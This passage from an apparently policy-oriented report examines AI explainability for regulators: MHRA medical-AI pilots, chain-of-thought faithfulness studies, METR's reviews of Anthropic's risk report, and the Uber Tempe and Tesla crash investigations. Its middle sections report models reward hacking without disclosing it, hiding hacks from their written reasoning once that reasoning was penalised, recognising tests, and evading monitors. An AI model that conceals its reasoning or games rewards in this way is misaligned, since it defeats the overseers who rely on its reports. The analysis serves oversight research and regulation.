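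Cinà and colleagues accept Ghassemi and colleagues' point that a heat map doesn't show what the model recognised in the highlighted area, but they respond that a health record has named entries. If an explanation singles out a patient's glucose and body mass index, they think the doctor can consider whether the output is sensible. The expert group's 97%-confident error is a good counterexample, because its inputs had names and its explanation was sensible.

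Two examples make a better case for explanations. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (2024) describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care partly from whether a priest had visited the patient. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2023) discusses a model that learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die, which was true only because the hospital had treated them especially aggressively in intensive care. A doctor who used the model to decide whom to admit might send these patients home.

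Testing on past records would not expose either flaw. Priests' visits and asthma predicted the outcomes in those records, so using them made the models more accurate. A randomised trial might reveal the asthma problem, but possibly only after patients were harmed. A doctor who saw a list of each model's main inputs and their effects could question both before anyone used the software.

So the MHRA has good reason to ask developers which inputs their models rely on, and to have clinicians examine the answer before approval, but much less reason to count an explanation on a doctor's screen as a safety measure. A developer who wants it counted as one should have to show, as Jabbour and colleagues tried to, that clinicians catch more errors with the explanation than without it.

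### What the MHRA has recommended since

The pilot report recommended that future guidance encourage explanations suited to the clinical question, the risk and the time available. It suggested that global explanations may be most useful to regulators, and explanations of individual cases to clinicians and patients. It also favoured confidence indicators, better training, and telling users what a model had left out. The suggestion about regulators has decent support, but the pilot's evidence for the one about clinicians and patients was little more than clinicians' stated preferences.

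A second phase with seven products ran from April 2025 to March 2026. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) ties explanations to the specific purposes of safe use, regulatory assessment, scientific validity and auditing. One product, PANProfiler, analyses images of bowel cancer tissue and links its results to measurements of what the tissue and tumour contain. The MHRA considers this easier to verify than a heat map alone, which is reasonable because a laboratory can measure the tissue again. The report advises manufacturers to work closely with clinical users when designing explanations, but doesn't require any particular method.

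The findings about human oversight may matter more for products like OncoFlow, whose safety case relies on doctors making the final decision. Participants warned that people check software less carefully once it has proved reliable. They suggested monitoring how long users spend reviewing outputs and how much they edit them. In the pilot, a monitoring system called FAMOS detected a pattern of over-reliance on AI at one of two hospitals. Tiredness, time pressure and distraction contributed. An explanation that makes doctors trust the software more could worsen the over-reliance.

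The second phase also showed why OncoFlow's results, which all came from virtual tests, need checking in hospitals. TORTUS, a product that writes up medical consultations, had a safeguard against users who try to manipulate it. The safeguard worked well in virtual tests but made no significant difference in real use, because real users weren't trying to manipulate the software.

In September 2026 an independent commission set up by the MHRA published recommendations for regulating AI in healthcare. The commission wants new AI models to start under close supervision, like learner drivers, and to gain fuller authorisation based on their performance, according to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). It also wants devices monitored continuously for as long as they are in use. In workshops for the commission, members of the public ranked accuracy as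 their top priority. HTN reports that the commission's proposals include more transparency for the people who use devices. The government has promised a formal response.

Staged authorisation would let the MHRA run the test that the OncoFlow project lacked. While a product was still under supervision, hospitals could show its explanations to a random half of the clinicians using it and count how many wrong recommendations each half caught.

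## Large language models: when the system describes its own reasoning

OncoFlow's software wrote out steps for doctors to read. When a language model writes out such steps before it answers, the text is called a chain of thought. In 2021 Reed and colleagues doubted that an AI system could by itself supply the narrative lawyers want. Language models now write such narratives on request, in fluent prose, and researchers have found several ways to check whether a narrative matches the computation that produced the answer.

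### How a model adds 36 and 59

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models, while it answered short questions, including the sum 36 + 59.

The model added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One path estimated the size of the answer, combining "about 36" with "about 60" to get "about 92". The other computed only the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 always ends in 5. Any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so the estimate only had to be accurate to within about five. Between 88 and 97, the only number ending in 5 is 95.

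When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, the correct answer, it said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, then added the tens, as children learn to do at school. The researchers found no carrying in the computation they traced. Lindsey and colleagues suggest the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, and learned to do sums separately, in whatever way improved its predictions. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the explanation was plausible but unfaithful.

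The tracing method comes from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. It has four steps:

1. The researchers train a second network to imitate parts of the first. The original's neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to read. The imitation uses millions of "features" instead, and its training rewards it for having only a few active at once.
2. They work out what each feature responds to. For addition, they ran every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted where a feature became active. A feature for the last digit makes a regular grid of dots, and one for the approximate total makes a diagonal band.
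3. For a single question, they calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. They draw the strongest connections as a graph and add an error term wherever the imitation differs from the original.
4. They go back to the original model, suppress or boost some of the features, and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

Without the last step, which serves the same purpose as swapping the text markers on the COVID-19 X-rays, the graph would describe only the imitation.

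Other models also seem to add without carrying. Kantamneni and Tegmark's *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a kind of helix. In a simplified version, every ten units make one full turn, so 36 ends six-tenths of the way round and 59 ends nine-tenths. Adding the two angles gives one and a half turns, which points to 5, the last digit of the sum.

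### How much the tracing covers

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, a graph captured only part of the computation, and a person needed hours to understand one for a prompt of a few dozen words. In the companion paper, the best imitation of a small 18-layer model predicted the same next word as the original only about half the time. Error terms make up the difference for the prompt under study, but nobody can interpret them.

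The addition study is good evidence about one sum and reasonable evidence about similar sums, but it provides little evidence of how often models misdescribe their own reasoning. A lawyer might want to know why a model recommended refusing a claim after reading a 40-page file, and no one has traced a model's reasoning over anything that long. Any attempt to explain that recommendation would produce the kind of best guess that Reed and colleagues described, with much more guesswork.

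The model explained its sum after answering, so the explanation could not have affected the answer. A chain of thought, by contrast, comes before the answer, and the words the model has already written are part of the input for those that follow. If the model had written "carry the 1" before giving a total, the total might well have depended on those words. This is a reason to expect a chain of thought to be more faithful than an explanation given afterwards, though it may still be unfaithful.

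### Hints that the reasoning left out

Anthropic tested chains of thought in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) by giving two models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. Some hints were correct and others deliberately wrong. One was a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint.

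Some switches happen by chance, because a model may answer the same question differently on a second try. The researchers estimated how many by counting switches to answers other than the hinted one. Suppose that on 100 four-option questions, a model switches to the hinted answer 30 times and to each of the two other answers 3 times. Then about 3 of the 30 switches probably happened by chance, and the hint caused the other 27. If 9 chains of thought mention the hint, the corrected rate is 9 out of 27, or 33%.

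Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. On potentially harmful prompts, the rates fell to 20% and 29%, The Decoder reports. In a separate experiment, models learned to exploit flaws in a scoring system (reward hacking) but disclosed this in fewer than 2% of cases. Training models to get more answers right made their reasoning more open at first, but openness soon levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder one.

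Both models are now old, and the exact percentages don't carry over to current ones. But a reviewer can still use the experiment's design to work out how much it means when a chain of thought doesn't mention a hint. Suppose a model gives 200 answers, bases 100 of them on a hint, and never mentions a hint it didn't use, so any mention proves that it relied on one. If it mentions the hint in 25% of the answers that relied on it, 25 chains of thought mention the hint and 175 don't. Of those 175, 75 belong to answers that relied on the hint. A chain of thought that doesn't mention the hint therefore lowers the probability that the model used it only slightly, from 50% to 43%.

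A regulator can therefore treat a system's statement that it relied on a factor as strong evidence that it did, and the lack of such a statement as only weak evidence that it did not. Heat maps were similar, in that a map that marked a text label gave grounds for investigation, while one that marked the lungs proved little.

### A penalty that reached the reasoning

How much regulators can infer from what a model's written reasoning leaves out also depends on how the developer trained the model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning as well as its work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the details. The run was small and did not contribute to any production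 model.

Over the course of training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

If the signs in the solutions are a fair guide, the number of hacks rose from 100 at the start to 126 by the end. The model's written reasoning revealed about 89 of the first 100 and about 80 of the 126. Someone who counted only the hacks mentioned there would have reported a 10% drop in hacks, while the number of unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to about 46.

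Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty did not take the reasoning into account. In that run, the amount of open discussion stayed roughly constant. Penalising the reasoning therefore probably caused the lack of open discussion in the other run, although two runs are a small sample. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Anthropic has the same problem as Google. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, includes the heading "Exposing the Chain of Thought Reasoning To Grading Pressure Quite a Lot". A reviewer who receives chains of thought as evidence should ask the developer whether they were graded at any point in training, because the text can't show this and only the developer has the records.

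### When written reasoning is informative

At the start of Google's run, before the penalty had much effect, the model discussed 88.8% of its reward hacks, which is more encouraging than it looks. In the example of 200 answers, that rate would reduce the chance that a clean chain of thought concealed something from 50% to about 10%. At the rate Google measured by the end of the run, the chance would be 27%.

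The task may partly explain why Google's model disclosed so much more than Anthropic's did in 2025. A model can use a hint such as "the answer is A" without any written working, just as Claude 3.5 Haiku could add two numbers without any. Copying such a hint is equally easy whether the question is hard or not, so this explanation can still hold even though, as The Decoder notes, models mentioned hints less often on harder questions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a version of the test in 2025 with hints that were themselves puzzles. When a model had to work something out to use the hint, its chain of thought almost always showed the work.

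The best evidence from 2026 concerns whether models can alter their reasoning on demand. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced a test in which a model must solve a problem while obeying a rule about its reasoning, such as answering a genetics question without writing "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such rules 61.9% of the time in its final answers but only 2.7% in its chain of thought. Control was weaker on harder problems and when models reasoned for longer. A model that can't keep one word out of its reasoning probably can't write a convincing false account of a long task.

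This evidence is indirect because it shows that models had trouble rewriting their reasoning, not how much the reasoning omits anyway. The finding also doesn't apply equally to all models. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on this kind of control than any current model, which nobody knew when Google released it because the test did not yet exist.

OpenAI has since become more pessimistic. Its *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* (2026), published in November, examined how well models can reason without writing anything down and how well they can control what they write. Both abilities would make written reasoning less useful to a monitor. Models that predicted text better to begin with were better at unwritten reasoning, and some design changes also improved it. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, and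 training on text from other models could both increase control. In March, OpenAI had found that more reinforcement learning went with less control, so the relationship between the two is unsettled. The researchers call their two measures imperfect but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor.

Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, describes one such design change, a technique called recurrent depth that OpenAI planned to use in its Astra model. The technique lets a model do part of its reasoning outside the usual written sequence, so reviewers have no text to read for that part.

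For now, a chain of thought is most useful for showing how a model reached its answer on long tasks that the model could not do without writing, such as comparing a patient's reports with a set of guidelines. It is least useful for quick judgements, which include many of the decisions that the law regulates. A model could take account of an applicant's surname using a fraction of the computation it needs to add 36 and 59, then write a page of reasoning that mentions only income and debts.

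A court would need to bear this in mind if a developer produced a saved chain of thought after an accident. The text dates from the time of the decision and, unlike a witness's memory, doesn't fade. It is reliable evidence of what the model wrote, and a claimant could use an alarming passage to show that the developer had a warning in its own logs. But to find out whether a stated reason actually led to the decision, an expert would have to change the fact it cited and rerun the same version of the model many times, because its answers vary.

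### Reading the neurons

A second way to model a system's reasoning is to examine its internal parts instead of what it writes. Circuit tracing does this using an imitation of the system, because most researchers consider individual neurons too hard to interpret. A network represents far more concepts than it has neurons, so on the standard view each neuron must help represent many unrelated concepts.

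If researchers learned to read a model's neurons directly, they could explain the system itself, without an imitation or error terms. This would help reviewers by removing one of the main reasons to doubt the account of how the model adds 36 and 59.

But even someone who knew the main function of every neuron would be far from knowing why a model made a particular decision, just as a list of engine parts doesn't explain why a particular car stalled.

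An evaluator could test an explanation based on neurons by using it to predict how a decision would change if some fact in the file were different, then changing that fact and checking the prediction. Accurate predictions on a few hundred unfamiliar cases would be more persuasive than good labels for the neurons, however many were labelled.

### METR reviews a claim of low risk

The developers of the largest models already use these kinds of evidence to argue that their systems are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, considers whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims the company doesn't want, which is known as misalignment. It covers models as of 15 July, including one used only internally, and concludes that the risk was low.

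The argument rests on several claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", which would let them do harm unnoticed. Another is that they are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere without the company knowing. A third is that monitoring would probably limit the damage if a model did misbehave.

To support the second claim, Anthropic cites its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the training processes it used, and an assessment of the models' behaviour. Some of this evidence is weak on its own. The training processes, for instance, make hidden misalignment only "somewhat unlikely". Weak pieces of evidence can together make a strong case only if they can fail independently. A model that recognised when it was being tested might behave well in more than one of these assessments,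 and Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

METR assessed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was probably low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or its efforts to train the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

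METR accepted the conclusion but rejected much of the argument for it. On that basis, a regulator could reasonably have let Anthropic keep using its July models, but could not have relied on the same reasoning for the next generation. An argument based on limited capabilities stops holding as capabilities improve, and OpenAI's November results suggest that models' ability to reason without writing it down, which is the ability most relevant to acting unnoticed, improves along with their other abilities.

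Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, though it made no redactions. METR (2026) had already raised doubts in March, when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Its main concern was that models' awareness of being tested weakened the results.

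In November METR published work on a different question, how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, this time with extensive access to non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from helping competitors.

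The October reviewers could publish all their conclusions, but they saw little beyond the developer's own report. Readers have to take most of the November review on trust, although its reviewers saw much more. Secrecy about methods that competitors could copy is understandable. A regulator could avoid this problem by receiving the evidence in confidence, as the Court of Justice required for trade secrets in CK's case, but it would need staff who could judge the evidence.

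They would have no agreed standard to judge it by. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of auditing is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but an outsider can hardly tell whether training made a model safer or just better at the tests. Google's run had the same problem, since one plausible measure improved while the behaviour got worse. Cotra wants companies to publish more of the underlying evidence so that outside researchers can work out what good evidence would look like.

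### What the largest developers must report

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must test these models, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, and keep technical documentation, including test results, that the Office can request. The postponement of July 2026 left these duties in force.

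California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Its most extensive requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, summarize their assessment of catastrophic risks and any role outside evaluators played. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours.

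These laws require developers to report test results, risk assessments and incidents, but not to show that a model's chain of thought is faithful or say whether they graded it during training. In California, a model deceiving its developer to get around controls is a critical safety incident if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. But a developer can report only the deception it detects. If its monitoring is as weak as METR suspected Anthropic's was, the state may receive few reports even if such incidents are common.

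## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe: reconstructing one failure

Driving software can be much easier to follow than a language model. After a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, investigators worked out without an explainability tool how the software had classified her and what path it had predicted for her at each stage of the last six seconds before impact.

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. Software from Uber's self-driving division had been driving the car at about 44 mph, with an operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates crashes to find their causes but does not assign blame. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving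 System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the NTSB's final report, and its *Vehicle Automation Report* concentrates on the software.

### The last six seconds

The software first combined data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) to detect objects, and labelled each one as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted where the object would go from its tracking history (its earlier positions) and from a goal that depended on the label. For example, it assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. Finally, it planned the car's speed and steering to avoid a collision.

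Some of the rules for predicting movement turned out to be dangerous:

- When an object's label changed, the software stopped using its tracking history.
- An object labelled "other" had no goal. The software assumed that it would stay still, and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.
- A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no goal either. The software could predict that the person would cross, but only from their movement while the label stayed "pedestrian".

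The NTSB used Uber's data to build a timeline:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the left lane and staying still, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
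| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and in its path |

The car's radar first detected the woman from about 350 feet away. Her successive positions would have shown that she was walking towards the car's lane, but the software stopped using them each time it changed her label. When a label lasted long enough for some history to build up, the software used that history but assumed the wrong goal for her, so it predicted that she would travel up the road like traffic.

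At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian. By 1.2 seconds she had moved too far for that to work, and the software classified the situation as an emergency for the first time.

Uber's software still didn't brake hard. It treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a crash required braking at more than 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s² each second. In an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second to check that the hazard was real and give the operator time to take over, but did not alert her. Uber had added this pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact,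 and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that removing the pause would not have prevented the crash. Braking that builds up by 5 m/s² each second takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², so the car would still have hit her at more than 30 mph. Uber later raised the build-up limit to 20 m/s² each second, which would have reduced the impact speed to a little over 20 mph. To avoid her altogether, the software would have had to predict her path during the four seconds when it kept changing her label.

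### The operator and the company

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put it. She looked down 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian, and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond in time.

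Uber could have done more to prevent the crash. About five months earlier, it had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Its self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager.

Uber had also arranged for Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its system on and its sensors working perfectly. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

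Uber knew that pedestrians crossed outside crosswalks. It used motorised dummies to train operators to look out for them, and operators told the NTSB that they encountered them routinely. But the software's designers did not design it to account for the possibility that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. Contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, all of which the NTSB attributed to an inadequate safety culture. The NTSB also cited the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors.

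The NTSB did not include the changing labels in the probable cause. It expected a system under development to make such errors, and criticised Uber for failing to manage the risk. This fits the argument of Reed and colleagues that official questions about what happened are really about how people ought to have behaved. But listing the operator first in the probable cause seems slightly inconsistent with the NTSB's own observation that humans are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. A company that relies on a person to do this for hours should expect her attention to wander.

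### The imagined crash and the real one

Reed and colleagues loosely based an imagined crash on this one. In it, a driverless car detects an object in the road and uses the outline from lidar to calculate a probability of 0.82 that it is a black plastic bag, so the car doesn't slow down. The sonar data about the object's shape takes longer to process. With both sets of data, the car calculates a probability of 0.91 that the object is a person, and brakes too late.

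The explanation includes each sensor's weight in the decision to brake, 0.6 for sonar and 0.4 for lidar. If sonar gave a 0.95 probability of a person and lidar gave 0.85, for instance, the combined figure would be 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.91. A human interpreter turns these findings into a story in which the car mistook a pedestrian for a bag and realised its mistake too late. A human driver in the same position gives nearly the same account and adds that anyone would have made that mistake.

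People also had to assemble the NTSB's account of the real crash, but it contains no probabilities or sensor weights. It gives the object's label at each moment and the rule the software applied to that label, which are more useful for judging how the software behaved. A careful driver who can't tell whether a distant shape is a car or a bicycle still remembers that it was moving, so a court could see at once from the labels and the rule, but not from a probability of 0.82, how the software fell short of such a driver.

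The real crash also supports Reed and colleagues' point that a human driver's explanation may be less reliable than a machine's. The operator told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the tablet to record problems with the software. According to the tablet's data, she had not touched it for 19 minutes.

### Where the explanation came from

The investigators combined several kinds of evidence:

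| Part of the account | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The car's speed, and the woman's label and predicted path | Uber's logs and a playback of the sensor data |
| Why a new label made her seem to be standing still | Uber's description of the software's design |
| Why the car did not brake hard | The design, and Uber's reasons for it |
| What the operator was doing | Video, tablet data and streaming records |
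| Whether later software would have avoided her | A simulation by Uber |

The investigators needed both the logs and the rule about tracking history. The logs showed how many times the label changed that night, and the rule explained why a moving object would suddenly seem to stop when its label changed from "vehicle, left lane" to "other, static".

The logs were readable because Uber had built the software in modules that passed named categories to one another. They also recorded part of the computation itself, since the module that predicted movement used the label "bicycle", whereas a heat map may only approximate a computation afterwards.

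No one explained why the software chose those labels. The NTSB writes at one point that the software never labelled the woman a pedestrian because she was away from a crosswalk. Elsewhere it says that the software could identify pedestrians but would not give them the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. An input-influence analysis might have shown whether the bicycle confused the classifier. Uber could fix the worst of the problem without that explanation, because software that keeps an object's history can predict its path even if the label is wrong.

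Much of this account depends on Uber's honesty, because the company supplied the logs and described the design. Its chief of staff for self-driving was also a member of the NTSB's vehicle automation group. Investigators could check some of the motion data against Volvo's separate recorders, but those did not store the labels that Uber's software gave to objects.

Uber also simulated the crash with its September 2018 software and reported that this version would have recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. That version included several changes, so the result does not show that any one of them would have been enough. By then, Uber's engineers had also known about the crash for six months.

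### When one network does the driving

Some newer driving systems are "end-to-end", meaning that a single neural network takes in camera images and puts out steering and speed. Such a network may never label an object or predict another road user's path in a form that people can read. If one had been driving in Tempe, its log might have contained only the images, the car's movements and the commands to the steering and brakes.

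An investigator could still experiment by feeding the recorded images to the same version of the network with the bicycle edited out, or with a crosswalk added under the woman's feet, to see whether it braked sooner. Once it did, she would need a simulator, because the recorded images would no longer match the car's position. If removing the bicycle made the car stop in time, the bicycle was part of the explanation. But she would have to guess what to change, whereas the Tempe logs pointed directly to the fault.

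Developers can also train a network to report the objects it detects, or to write a sentence explaining each manoeuvre. These outputs are as informative as Uber's labels only if the driving depends on them. A written explanation, like a language model's chain of thought, may not give the real reason for an action. If the network's explanation is that the car is slowing for a cyclist, an investigator can remove the cyclist from the images and check whether the car still slows.

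Regulators have started to specify what cars must record. The *DSSAD guidance document* from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, summarises United Nations guidance on data storage for automated driving. The car should log when the system switches on or off and when it leaves the conditions it was designed for. In a collision, the car should also store data on its motion and from its sensors. According to GlobalAutoRegs, negotiators proposed in April 2026 to make camera images compulsory from 7 seconds before to 7 seconds after the triggering event. Those images would have covered the whole time Uber's software was tracking the woman.

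These records are good evidence of who was in control. TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* explains that in Great Britain, if a log showed that the system was driving, the company legally responsible for the system would be liable, not the person in the driver's seat. The records may be much less useful for explaining why the system failed. Unless the rules also require a car to save its internal labels and predicted paths, a maker could follow the rules and still record less than Uber did in 2018.

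Images can also mislead. The forward-facing video from Tempe makes the crash look almost unavoidable, because the woman becomes visible only about 2 seconds before the impact. Investigators who visited the road at night could see considerably better than the video suggested. In a police test, an officer driving the same car could make out a colleague with a bicycle when the car was 637 feet from the crash site.

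### Fifty thousand trips

Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Across all its test sites, the company had recorded 37 earlier crashes and incidents in self-driving mode since September 2016. In 33 of them, another vehicle had hit the test car. The test car had struck something in only two. In one it hit a bent post, and in the other it hit a parked car while the operator was steering to avoid an oncoming vehicle. A regulator could reasonably have concluded from these figures that other drivers were the main problem.

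The test trips were far too few to measure the risk of a fatal crash. By the 3/*n* rule from the hip-fracture case, 50,000 trips without a fatal crash are compatible with a rate as high as one in about 17,000 trips. On an 11.2-mile route, that is about one death every 190,000 miles, while human drivers in the US cover tens of millions of miles for each death. The operators also affected the crash record. If they had braked for pedestrians whom the software failed to predict, those encounters would not appear among the crashes.

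Even a reliable crash rate, however high or low, would not have shown whether the software, the operator or the pedestrian was at fault in this crash. If Uber's cars had killed half as many people per mile as human drivers, the software would still have stopped using the woman's earlier positions whenever its label for her changed, and Uber could still have corrected that before the crash.

Reed and colleagues agree that overall figures are of little help after a crash, because they only show whether the car was safe enough to be on the road, and regulators and insurers must already have decided that it was. In Arizona that assumption was wrong. The state let companies test self-driving cars with a person inside if they obeyed existing laws, and had no process for reviewing the cars' safety. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), invited companies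 to submit safety self-assessments but did not require them. Uber published one in November 2018, eight months after the crash.

### Turning one crash into a test

In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for approving fully autonomous vehicles (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). They take effect in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). NHTSA had asked for public comments on the draft in January 2026, partly to help decide how the draft might relate to future US rules (NHTSA, 2026).

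Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a draft of the regulations based on a "safety case", a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough. The regulations do not set a maximum crash rate. Makers must test their systems in simulation, on tracks and on real roads (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). They must also have audited safety procedures and monitor their cars in service (Xinhua, *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role*, 2026). In February, negotiators were still discussing how much documentation a safety case should include (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

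What investigators learned in Tempe would fit naturally in a safety case. A regulator could ask any maker of a modular system whether the system keeps an object's history when the object's label changes, then force the label to change in a simulation and check the predicted path. The regulator could not ask that question about an end-to-end system, but could still test how it responds to a person pushing a bicycle across an unlit or dimly lit road at various speeds and angles. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, ran a similar test with a motorised dummy and a standard Volvo XC90. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

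The test also needs a standard for passing. In May 2026 the UK proposed that makers explain how they apply the standard of a "competent and careful human driver", according to GlobalAutoRegs. The Tempe crash provides an example. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to respond, so software that detects the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact and does nothing for more than 4 seconds clearly fails.

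Regulators can study failures before anyone dies. Reed and colleagues suggest reviewing failures during training as if they were real accidents, and Uber had plenty of encounters with pedestrians outside crosswalks that could have been reviewed this way. *Explainability and Standards for Connected, Cooperative, Automated Mobility (CCAM)* (Balcombe, 2023) separates the testing that justifies a car's authorisation from the monitoring of how it behaves on real roads. A reconstruction connects the two, because a fault that investigators find on the road can become a test for the next car.

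Passing that test would not show that a car is safe overall. The car could have other faults, and correcting this one might create another. Uber had introduced the braking pause to prevent unnecessary emergency stops, so removing it could have caused more of them. The company reported no increase, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, compared with up to 45 mph in Tempe. Only a count of false alarms over many miles at normal speeds could show whether the correction had made the car safer.

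In a lawsuit, a claimant could point to a specific fault as something the maker could have corrected, and Uber's training materials would help to show that the company had foreseen the danger. But US law does not let claimants use the NTSB's report as evidence in a civil action for damages, so they would need to obtain the logs and an explanation of the design themselves.

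## Benavides v. Tesla: proving a defect with and without the system's records

After the Tempe crash, Uber gave investigators its logs and explained how its software worked. The people who sued Tesla over a death in Florida spent years asking for the most detailed record of the crash, which Tesla told them it didn't have. They eventually recovered the record from the wrecked car's computer, and it showed what the car had detected. They won about $243 million, but much of their case concerned the driver, the road and Tesla's advertising, and didn't depend on how the software reached its outputs.

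### The crash in Key Largo

On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S along Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road in Key Largo, with the driver-assistance system Autopilot switched on. Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and controls its speed, which it limited to 45 mph on roads of this kind, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and driving at 62 mph. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the couple standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

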